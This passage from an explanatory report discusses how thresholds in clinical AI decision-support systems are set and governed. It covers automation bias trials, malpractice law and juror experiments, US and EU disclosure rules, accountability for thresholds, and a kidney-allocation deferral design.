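Withholding the prediction brought unneeded treatment back to its original level, but clinicians still missed more needed treatment than they did without AI. They may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it wasn't one. How much withholding helps depends on how much worse it is to miss a needed treatment than to give an unneeded one. With equal numbers of patients who need treatment and patients who don't, withholding undoes about half of the harm from misleading predictions if the two errors are equally bad, but only about a seventh if a missed treatment is five times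 as bad.

The estimates have wide margins of error, and clinicians may be more careful with real patients. Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before missed only slightly more treatment when the system deferred, though they also differed from the others in age and training. A hospital that wants its software to make no recommendation in doubtful cases should still measure what its clinicians do in those cases.

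Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, affects even clinicians who have learned about it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its answers. Each worked through six cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group scored 84.9%; after adjustment, the difference was 14 points. About 70% of the physicians consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

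How a system presents its advice can matter as much as how often the advice is wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians a dermatology assistant that cites its sources, and the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When physicians started with the right answer and the assistant gave a wrong one, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. An update that only adds citations could therefore change patients' treatment even if the system's recommendations stay the same.

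*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. In its trial, pathologists adopted a wrong AI answer to the patient's detriment in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. The rate was low partly because the AI was wrong only 120 times. Pathologists followed it into error in about one in ten of those cases. A hospital that monitors automation bias should also report this second rate, because the overall rate will rise if the model gets worse, even if clinicians are equally careful.

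Evidence from routine care is scarcer. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study of 16 Kenyan primary care clinics in which reviewers found actively harmful AI recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient visits. Clinicians kept more than half of them (67) in the final notes. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure between clinics with and without the AI, and the researchers attributed no serious harm to it.

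Correcting drift can also change clinicians' behaviour. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. They practised with an AI that was 94% accurate and then worked without it. Those who had seen the AI's original, overly cautious probabilities became better at judging their own uncertainty, but those who had seen properly calibrated probabilities did not. Experienced clinicians may respond differently, but a hospital that recalibrates its model from 33% back to 17% also changes the numbers its doctors have learned to interpret. Doctors who used to act at a displayed 33% may keep waiting for that number, so the hospital should measure the joint operating point again after recalibrating.

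## Accountability when the system and the clinician disagree

Suppose a decision-support system recommends a scan for a patient with chest pain, but the doctor decides against it and the patient dies of a clot in the lung. The family's lawyer will ask why the doctor ignored the recommendation. The doctor may answer that the system recommends scans at a 2% risk, a threshold almost nobody in the specialty would use. The dispute is then about the threshold, which may have been set by someone who never met the patient or the doctor.

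Courts have decided very few cases about AI advice, so lawyers reason from older law on negligence, guidelines and defective products. That law can support several different thresholds for the same patient.

### Custom, guidelines and the standard of care

A patient who sues for negligence must show that the doctor's care fell below a legal standard and that this caused the harm. US courts traditionally based this standard on custom, meaning what competent doctors in the same specialty usually do. English courts use a similar test from *Bolam* (1957), which protects a doctor who followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts. Since *Bolitho* (1997), a judge can reject such a practice if it has no logical basis.

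A standard of care based on custom favours clinicians' revealed thresholds. If most emergency doctors don't scan patients with a 4% risk, a doctor who sends such a patient home without a scan has probably met the standard, even if a careful calculation would put the testing threshold at 2%.

Courts occasionally overrule a whole profession's threshold. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a woman lost part of her sight because her ophthalmologists didn't test her for glaucoma until she was 32. The profession didn't routinely test people under 40, since only about 1 in 25,000 of them had the disease. Washington's Supreme Court found the doctors negligent anyway, because the test was cheap and harmless, though few courts have followed the decision. Leaving false alarms aside, a duty to test at a risk of 1 in 25,000 implies that a missed case is at least 25,000 times as bad as a needless test.

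Many US states have moved from judging doctors by what doctors usually do to judging them by what a reasonable doctor would do. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law often influence judges, approved a restatement of malpractice law that lets a jury find customary care inadequate. This change gives guidelines more influence, but they remain evidence that expert witnesses can dispute, and whether a doctor followed one does not by itself decide the case. *Practice Guidelines and Malpractice Litigation* (Hyams et al., 1995) found that guidelines mattered to the proof of negligence in fewer than 7% of 259 claims, and that lawyers used them against doctors more often than in their defence.

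American law has its own version of the threshold formula. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand proposed that failing to take a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm. For the man with a cough and a 12% chance of pneumonia, this gives the same answers as the treatment threshold. Sending him home without antibiotics is negligent at a cost ratio of 9:1 but not at 5:1. Hand's formula also needs a cost ratio, and courts seldom apply it to doctors.

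The law on consent favours the patient's own weighting of harms and benefits. In *Montgomery* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant, and about reasonable alternatives. Many US states have a similar rule. A doctor who applies a customary threshold without telling the patient could therefore be liable if the patient would have chosen differently.

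Lawsuits probably also push thresholds down. A patient with a missed cancer has an obvious injury to sue over, but someone who had an unnecessary scan usually doesn't. If enough doctors respond by testing more, their lower threshold becomes the custom.

### When the system follows a guideline and the clinician departs from it

A system that applies a stroke score might recommend an anticoagulant for a 77-year-old man with atrial fibrillation who has survived a bleed in the brain. His doctor might withhold it because of the bleed, and the patient might then have a stroke.

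The doctor has a good defence, since the edoxaban trial in such patients found much more bleeding and no clear reduction in strokes. But the doctor must have had a reason at the time. If the doctor wrote "He had a brain bleed in March", another doctor can check that. If the override has no explanation, the record doesn't show whether the doctor thought about the bleed or just clicked the alert away.

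It is fair to ask whether the hospital knew that the score came from trials that excluded people like this man, and whether it let doctors depart from the advice without penalty. If it ranked doctors by how often they accepted recommendations, it shares responsibility when a doctor wrongly accepts one. It also can't treat the guideline as an order, because guideline panels tell doctors to use judgement.

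A vendor that advertises guideline-based advice should have to show that its software applies the guideline correctly, including the exclusions, the strength of each recommendation and the risk equation meant for each threshold. It shouldn't have to defend the guideline panel's values, provided it told the hospital whose values they were.

Patients can rarely win damages from the panel that wrote a guideline. When people with Lyme disease sued the Infectious Diseases Society of America over its guideline, a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that the disputed statements were medical opinions and rejected their claim. A panel answers mostly to its readers, who can demand that it publish its reasons, declare its members' interests and correct its mistakes.

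### How potential jurors judge a rejected recommendation

Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, but lawyers settle them based on what they expect a jury to do. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how jurors might judge physicians who use AI, using a representative sample of 2,000 US adults. Each participant read one of four scenarios in which an AI system recommended standard or nonstandard care and a physician accepted or rejected the recommendation. In every scenario, the physician's decision harmed the patient.

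Participants judged physicians more favourably if they gave standard care, and also if they accepted the AI's advice. Accepting advice to give standard care therefore reduced a physician's risk of liability, but rejecting advice to give nonstandard care, and giving standard care instead, offered no similar protection. Of the four combinations of AI advice and physician decision, a physician is in the weakest position when the AI recommends the care in the guideline and the physician departs from it.

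In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) told 652 US adults about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed, and another 682 about one sued for missing lung cancer. Some participants read that no AI was involved, some that the AI had also missed the problem, and some that the AI had found it. Two further groups also learned how often the AI was wrong. The table shows the share who thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care.

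| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34% | 56% |
| AI found it | 73% | 79% |
| AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 49% | 73% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every scenario. In the brain bleed case, the share of participants who sided with the patient was 23 percentage points higher when the AI had found the bleed than when it had also missed it. Telling participants that half of the AI's alarms were false removed that difference. Disclosing the error rate had a smaller effect in the cancer case, and that effect could have been due to chance.

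A hospital that lowers its system's alert threshold exposes its clinicians to more lawsuits over dismissed alerts, unless the court also hears how often such alerts are wrong. If a well-calibrated system treats a missed case as nine times worse than a false alert, nine out of ten alerts for patients just above the threshold are false. A clinician could correctly dismiss those nine, but a jury would hear only about the one dismissed in error. Some clinicians would presumably protect themselves by accepting alerts they disagree with, which would lower the threshold for patients' care even further.

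Both experiments used short written cases, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, see the patient and argue with one another. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often doctors would lose at trial, though the direction of the effects is more believable.

### When the system follows local practice that departs from a guideline

Suppose a hospital has trained its software on its own emergency doctors' decisions about whom to test for heart attacks. A woman arrives with nausea and worrying blood results. Her risk is well above the guidelines' 2% threshold for testing, but the local doctors usually don't test such patients, so the software recommends against it. The doctor on duty agrees and sends the woman home, where she has a heart attack.

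In a state whose courts defer to custom, this doctor may avoid liability because colleagues would have done the same. That defence is weaker when software influences what colleagues do. Doctors at the Cleveland Clinic who used a decision tool prescribed differently from those who didn't. A widely used system can therefore create the custom that later protects its users, and a court that follows that custom would be deferring to the vendor's threshold.

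A doctor who ignores the software and orders the test is in a stronger legal position, but may face questions about cost or crowding. The hospital should guarantee that it will not discipline anyone for following a national guideline that conflicts with the local system's recommendation.

The hospital bears the most responsibility here because it chose to copy local practice. US courts have long held that hospitals owe patients a duty of their own. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court let the jury consider the hospital's own bylaws as evidence of the standard of care. Similarly, a written local threshold could become evidence against a doctor who departs from it, or against the hospital if it has no good reason for the number. An expert can test a reason such as "We treat at 8% instead of 5% because our patients are older and bleed more,"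 but "This is what our doctors do" leaves open whether they are right.

Writing nothing down would be a mistake, though some hospitals may think it safer. A lawyer can reconstruct the threshold from the software's recommendations, and the hospital would then have no record that it had considered patients' interests.

A vendor's responsibility depends on what it told the hospital. In the US, a manufacturer can often meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. A vendor has a much better defence if it disclosed that its model predicts what doctors did, not which patients were ill, than if it described the output as a risk of heart attack. The guideline panel bears little responsibility if its advice was clear and current. If hospitals depart from that advice because it is out of date, the panel should explain why it hasn't revised the guideline.

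### When the system has drifted without anyone noticing

Suppose the hospital intends a cut-off of 16.7%, but the model has begun to display half of each patient's true risk. For a patient with a true risk of 25%, it displays 12.5% and gives no alert, so the doctor has no recommendation to accept or reject. If the patient looked seriously ill, the doctor should have acted anyway, but nobody can reasonably blame the doctor for failing to notice that the model had changed.

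The hospital is responsible for looking for shifts, but it can't be expected to find them all, because a single hospital may need nearly two years to detect a small one. A fair test would be whether it took the steps that make detection possible, such as storing the predicted probabilities, checking outcomes near the cut-off and acting on warnings. A hospital that did all this and still missed a small shift shouldn't be blamed, but it would be careless never to store the probabilities.

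A vendor can cause drift by sending an update, so it should have to tell customers beforehand if the update changes the model's probabilities. The vendor is also often the only party that can compare results across hospitals. If three hospitals report getting too few alerts and the vendor doesn't warn the others, it is at fault for the harm that follows.

Guideline bodies can share responsibility too. A clinic that took up the American Heart Association's 2023 suggestion to use PREVENT within the existing guidelines would have raised its effective statin threshold while believing it was up to date. A body that publishes a new risk equation should publish the matching treatment threshold with it.

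### Which rules require anyone to disclose a threshold

US law exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions: it must not analyse images or signals, must work from medical information, must support a health professional's decision, and must let that professional review the basis of its recommendations instead of relying primarily on them. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets these conditions.

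In one of its examples, FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for a tool that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same tool predicted an event in the next 24 hours, FDA would regulate it, because a clinician facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. Software that advises patients directly also counts as a device, although FDA doesn't enforce the requirements for some lower-risk products.

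FDA recommends that vendors meet the independent-review condition by describing the intended patients, inputs, general method, data and validation results, and by pointing out missing information about the individual patient. The list doesn't include the threshold or the cost ratio, so a vendor could follow every item and still leave the clinician unable to tell why the software recommends treatment at 10% instead of 20%. The guidance isn't binding, and FDA was under pressure to ask for less. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that it imposed unnecessary conditions.

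Since January 2025, another set of US rules has required developers who want federal certification for electronic health record software to give users 31 "source attributes" for any predictive tool they supply. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of them, including the tool's output, intended use, funding and training data. They don't include the threshold either, though the performance figures can help a hospital work out what a given threshold implies.

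Even these requirements are about to end. In October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, finalised a rule called HTI-5 that removes them. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. ONC scaled back its proposal but kept the removal of the attributes. It had proposed to drop 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, according to ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, and settled on 14, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*.

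Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's reasons. Clinicians rarely opened the information during care, compliance was expensive, and ONC considers the safety of algorithms a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most commenters on the proposal opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the information's real readers were the hospital staff who buy and monitor software. This is a strong objection because they are the people who could act on a badly chosen threshold.

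The nondiscrimination rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids most healthcare providers from discriminating through decision-support tools. Since May 2025, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Because this search is based on inputs, it can miss unequal thresholds. PREVENT, for example, leaves out race but still results in a higher effective threshold for Black adults. A provider looking only for race among the inputs wouldn't find this problem, though the general ban would still apply. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) said the source attributes could help clinicians comply with this rule, but from 28 December clinicians can no longer count on having them.

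The European Union's AI Act goes further. It treats emergency triage software, and most AI in medical devices that need outside review, as high-risk. Article 14 requires vendors to design such systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse a recommendation. Under Article 26, a hospital that uses one must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act originally set start dates of August 2026 for triage software and August 2027 for medical devices. The EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves those dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

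Annex IV is the part of the Act that comes closest to requiring vendors to give reasons for a threshold. It requires their technical documentation to cover, among other things, the main design choices and their rationale, what the system is designed to optimise, and any trade-offs. A threshold that trades missed cases against false alarms seems to fit that description. But vendors write this documentation for regulators, and hospitals get only the instructions for use, which must state the system's accuracy and limitations.

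The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that vendors put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the vendor was careless. Every threshold misses some patients, so a miss doesn't automatically make the software defective. The patient would have to argue that the software was less safe than people are entitled to expect, for example because its cut-off departed from a well-known guideline without warning. Vendors also remain liable for defects that arise from updates under their control, which matters if the system drifts after release.

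The Directive doesn't require vendors to publish anything, but once a patient has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the vendor refuses, the court can presume that the product was defective. Disclosure could reveal the reasons for a threshold, but only after someone has been hurt. A hospital that substantially modifies the software outside the manufacturer's control can also become liable as its manufacturer. Moving a cut-off within a range the vendor allows probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification, but moving it far outside that range might.

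| Rule | Threshold disclosed? | Reasons disclosed? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on decision support | Not on the recommended list | Not on the recommended list |
| US source attributes, until 28 December 2026 | Not required | Not required |
| US nondiscrimination rule | Not required | Not required |
| EU AI Act | Probably, to regulators | Probably, to regulators |
| EU Product Liability Directive | If a court orders it | If a court orders it |

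None of these rules guarantees that the clinician or the patient will learn the threshold before making a decision.

### Can clinicians answer for a threshold they can't see?

Professional bodies usually hold that the clinician remains responsible. The US Federation of State Medical Boards took this position in 2024, advising that physicians are accountable for harm from the AI tools they use and should be ready to explain why they followed or rejected a recommendation. This makes sense because the clinician is the only person who has examined the patient, and some doctors would stop checking the system if they could blame it. Patients also need someone who can't pass every question on to a software company.

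The argument works best for facts about the patient. A doctor can see that a man has had a brain bleed, and should answer for ignoring it. The argument works badly for the threshold, because a doctor who sees only "treatment recommended" can't tell whether the patient's risk is 11% or 60%, or whether the system counts a missed case as five or fifty times as bad as a needless treatment. Even a doctor who knows the cut-off usually can't change it, and no doctor can tell from the patients seen in a single shift that it has drifted.

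The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame when a largely automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Clinicians risk being put in this position. FDA's exemption for decision-support software assumes that a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation, but a clinician who doesn't know how the software weighs the harm of unnecessary treatment against the harm of missed treatment can review only part of that basis.

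A fairer division would hold people responsible for what they could have seen and changed. The clinician would answer for applying or rejecting the advice, given what was known about the patient. The hospital would answer for the threshold, for telling clinicians what it is, and for checking that it still holds. The vendor would answer for the model and for any cut-off it doesn't let the hospital change. Courts won't necessarily divide liability this way, but a hospital can do so in its own policies and contracts.

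### A named owner, recorded reasons and a way to settle disputes

Each threshold needs a named owner with the authority to change it. A senior clinician in the department is a better choice than someone in the IT office, because setting the threshold requires judging how bad each error is for patients. The owner should review the threshold whenever the guideline changes, the vendor updates the model or monitoring suggests drift, and should be able to switch the system off. Doctors should be able to find the owner's name, the threshold and the reasons for it from the alert.

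The purchase contract has to give the owner enough information to do this. Nonalgorithmic suggests that hospitals write the 31 source attributes into their contracts and require them again with every update. Hospitals should also include the threshold, the cost ratio it implies, and a right to advance notice of changes. A small hospital may lack the bargaining power to get these terms alone, so a group of hospitals could agree on a standard clause.

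When clinicians reject advice, the record should distinguish between disagreement about risk and disagreement about the threshold. A short menu would be enough:

- The patient doesn't want this.
- I know something that the system doesn't.
- I think the displayed risk is wrong.
- I agree with the risk but wouldn't act on it.

If clinicians give the third reason for most overrides, the owner should check the model's calibration. If they mostly give the fourth, the owner should take the cost ratio back to the committee. Asking for a reason every time would waste clinicians' time and produce careless answers, so the hospital could ask only when the displayed risk is well above the cut-off. It should also let clinicians record a reason when they treat a patient without an alert from the system.

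The US government's WISeR pilot, in which AI systems help decide whether Medicare will approve certain treatments in advance, shows how useful such records can be. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and after human review the figure was 84%, according to Nonalgorithmic. Reviewers therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI hadn't. The vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denials, which gives them a reason to prefer a strict threshold. The public learned of the reversals only because the government had kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued to get them.

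The hospital also needs a rule for disagreements that can't wait for a committee. With a cut-off of 16.7%, for example, the clinician could decide alone when the displayed risk is below 30%, since patients near the cut-off have little to gain or lose. Above 30%, a clinician who wants to reject the advice would ask a colleague first, unless the patient has refused treatment or there is no time. The colleague should form an opinion before seeing the system's advice, to avoid simply siding with it.

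### A formal design from kidney allocation

Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) worked out a rule of this kind mathematically in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* In the United States, nearly 30% of kidneys recovered from deceased donors never reach a patient. The organisations that place kidneys offer each one to patients in a fixed order, and the kidney deteriorates until someone accepts it. They can offer a kidney out of sequence to place it faster, but this is unfair to the patients they skip.

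The system estimates the probability p that someone will accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. Keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal sequence has a cost of 1, and needlessly sending an easy one out of sequence has a cost of β (beta). The expected costs are:

Keeping the normal order = 1 − p

Going out of sequence = β × p

Going out of sequence is better when p, the chance that a kidney is not hard to place, is below 1/(1 + β). The researchers set β to 0.5, which makes risking the loss of a kidney twice as bad as needlessly skipping patients and puts the threshold at two-thirds. Going out of sequence is therefore better when the chance that a kidney is hard to place is above one-third, the threshold the usual formula gives for a 2:1 ratio of harms.

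Two simple models with human-readable rules each produce a 99% confidence interval for p. A model recommends an action only if its whole interval lies on one side of the threshold. If at least one model makes a recommendation and the other doesn't contradict it, the system follows that recommendation. Otherwise it refers the kidney for review. In a test on 21,574 kidneys, the system decided 93.5% of cases and referred the rest.

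Referring a case only when the uncertainty could change the decision is a good principle for hospitals too. If the cut-off is 16.7%, a reviewer has no reason to argue about the exact figure when a patient's risk is somewhere between 30% and 50%, but does when it is somewhere between 10% and 25%, because that range includes the cut-off.

The results suggest, however, that kidneys should also be referred to reviewers when only one model makes a recommendation. Those recommendations matched what had happened to the kidney in only 57% or 61% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 85% when both models recommended the same action. This stricter rule would have left the system to decide 79.4% of cases and sent 20.6% to reviewers, who might not have time for so many urgent decisions.

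The design also addresses bad habits in past practice. Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent based on GPT-6 compare the models' 113 rules with published research, and it proposed keeping 62, referring 43 to physicians and reversing 8. One of the 8 sent certain kidneys out of sequence because the donor's blood showed signs of acute kidney injury. Doctors had often refused such kidneys, but recent studies suggest that many of them work well after transplant. A hospital whose system had learned from local practice could check its rules the same way, with clinicians making the final decision on each one, because reading 113 rules is far easier than reviewing thousands of decisions.

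The researchers tested all this on past data, with a more complex model in place of the human reviewers, so the study doesn't show whether people would decide the referred cases well. That question needs testing, because clinicians in the experiment on withheld predictions missed more needed treatment when the system deferred to them than when they worked without AI.

The choice of β also determines whether the system or a reviewer makes the decision. For one group of kidneys, a model's interval ran from 49.9% to 66.3%, just below the threshold of 66.7%, so the system sent them out of sequence. If β had been 0.55 instead of 0.5, the threshold would have been 64.5% and those kidneys would have gone to a reviewer. Pollack and colleagues chose β themselves and left asking transplant professionals for their ratio to future research. A hospital that adopted the design would first need the person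 responsible for its threshold to set β.
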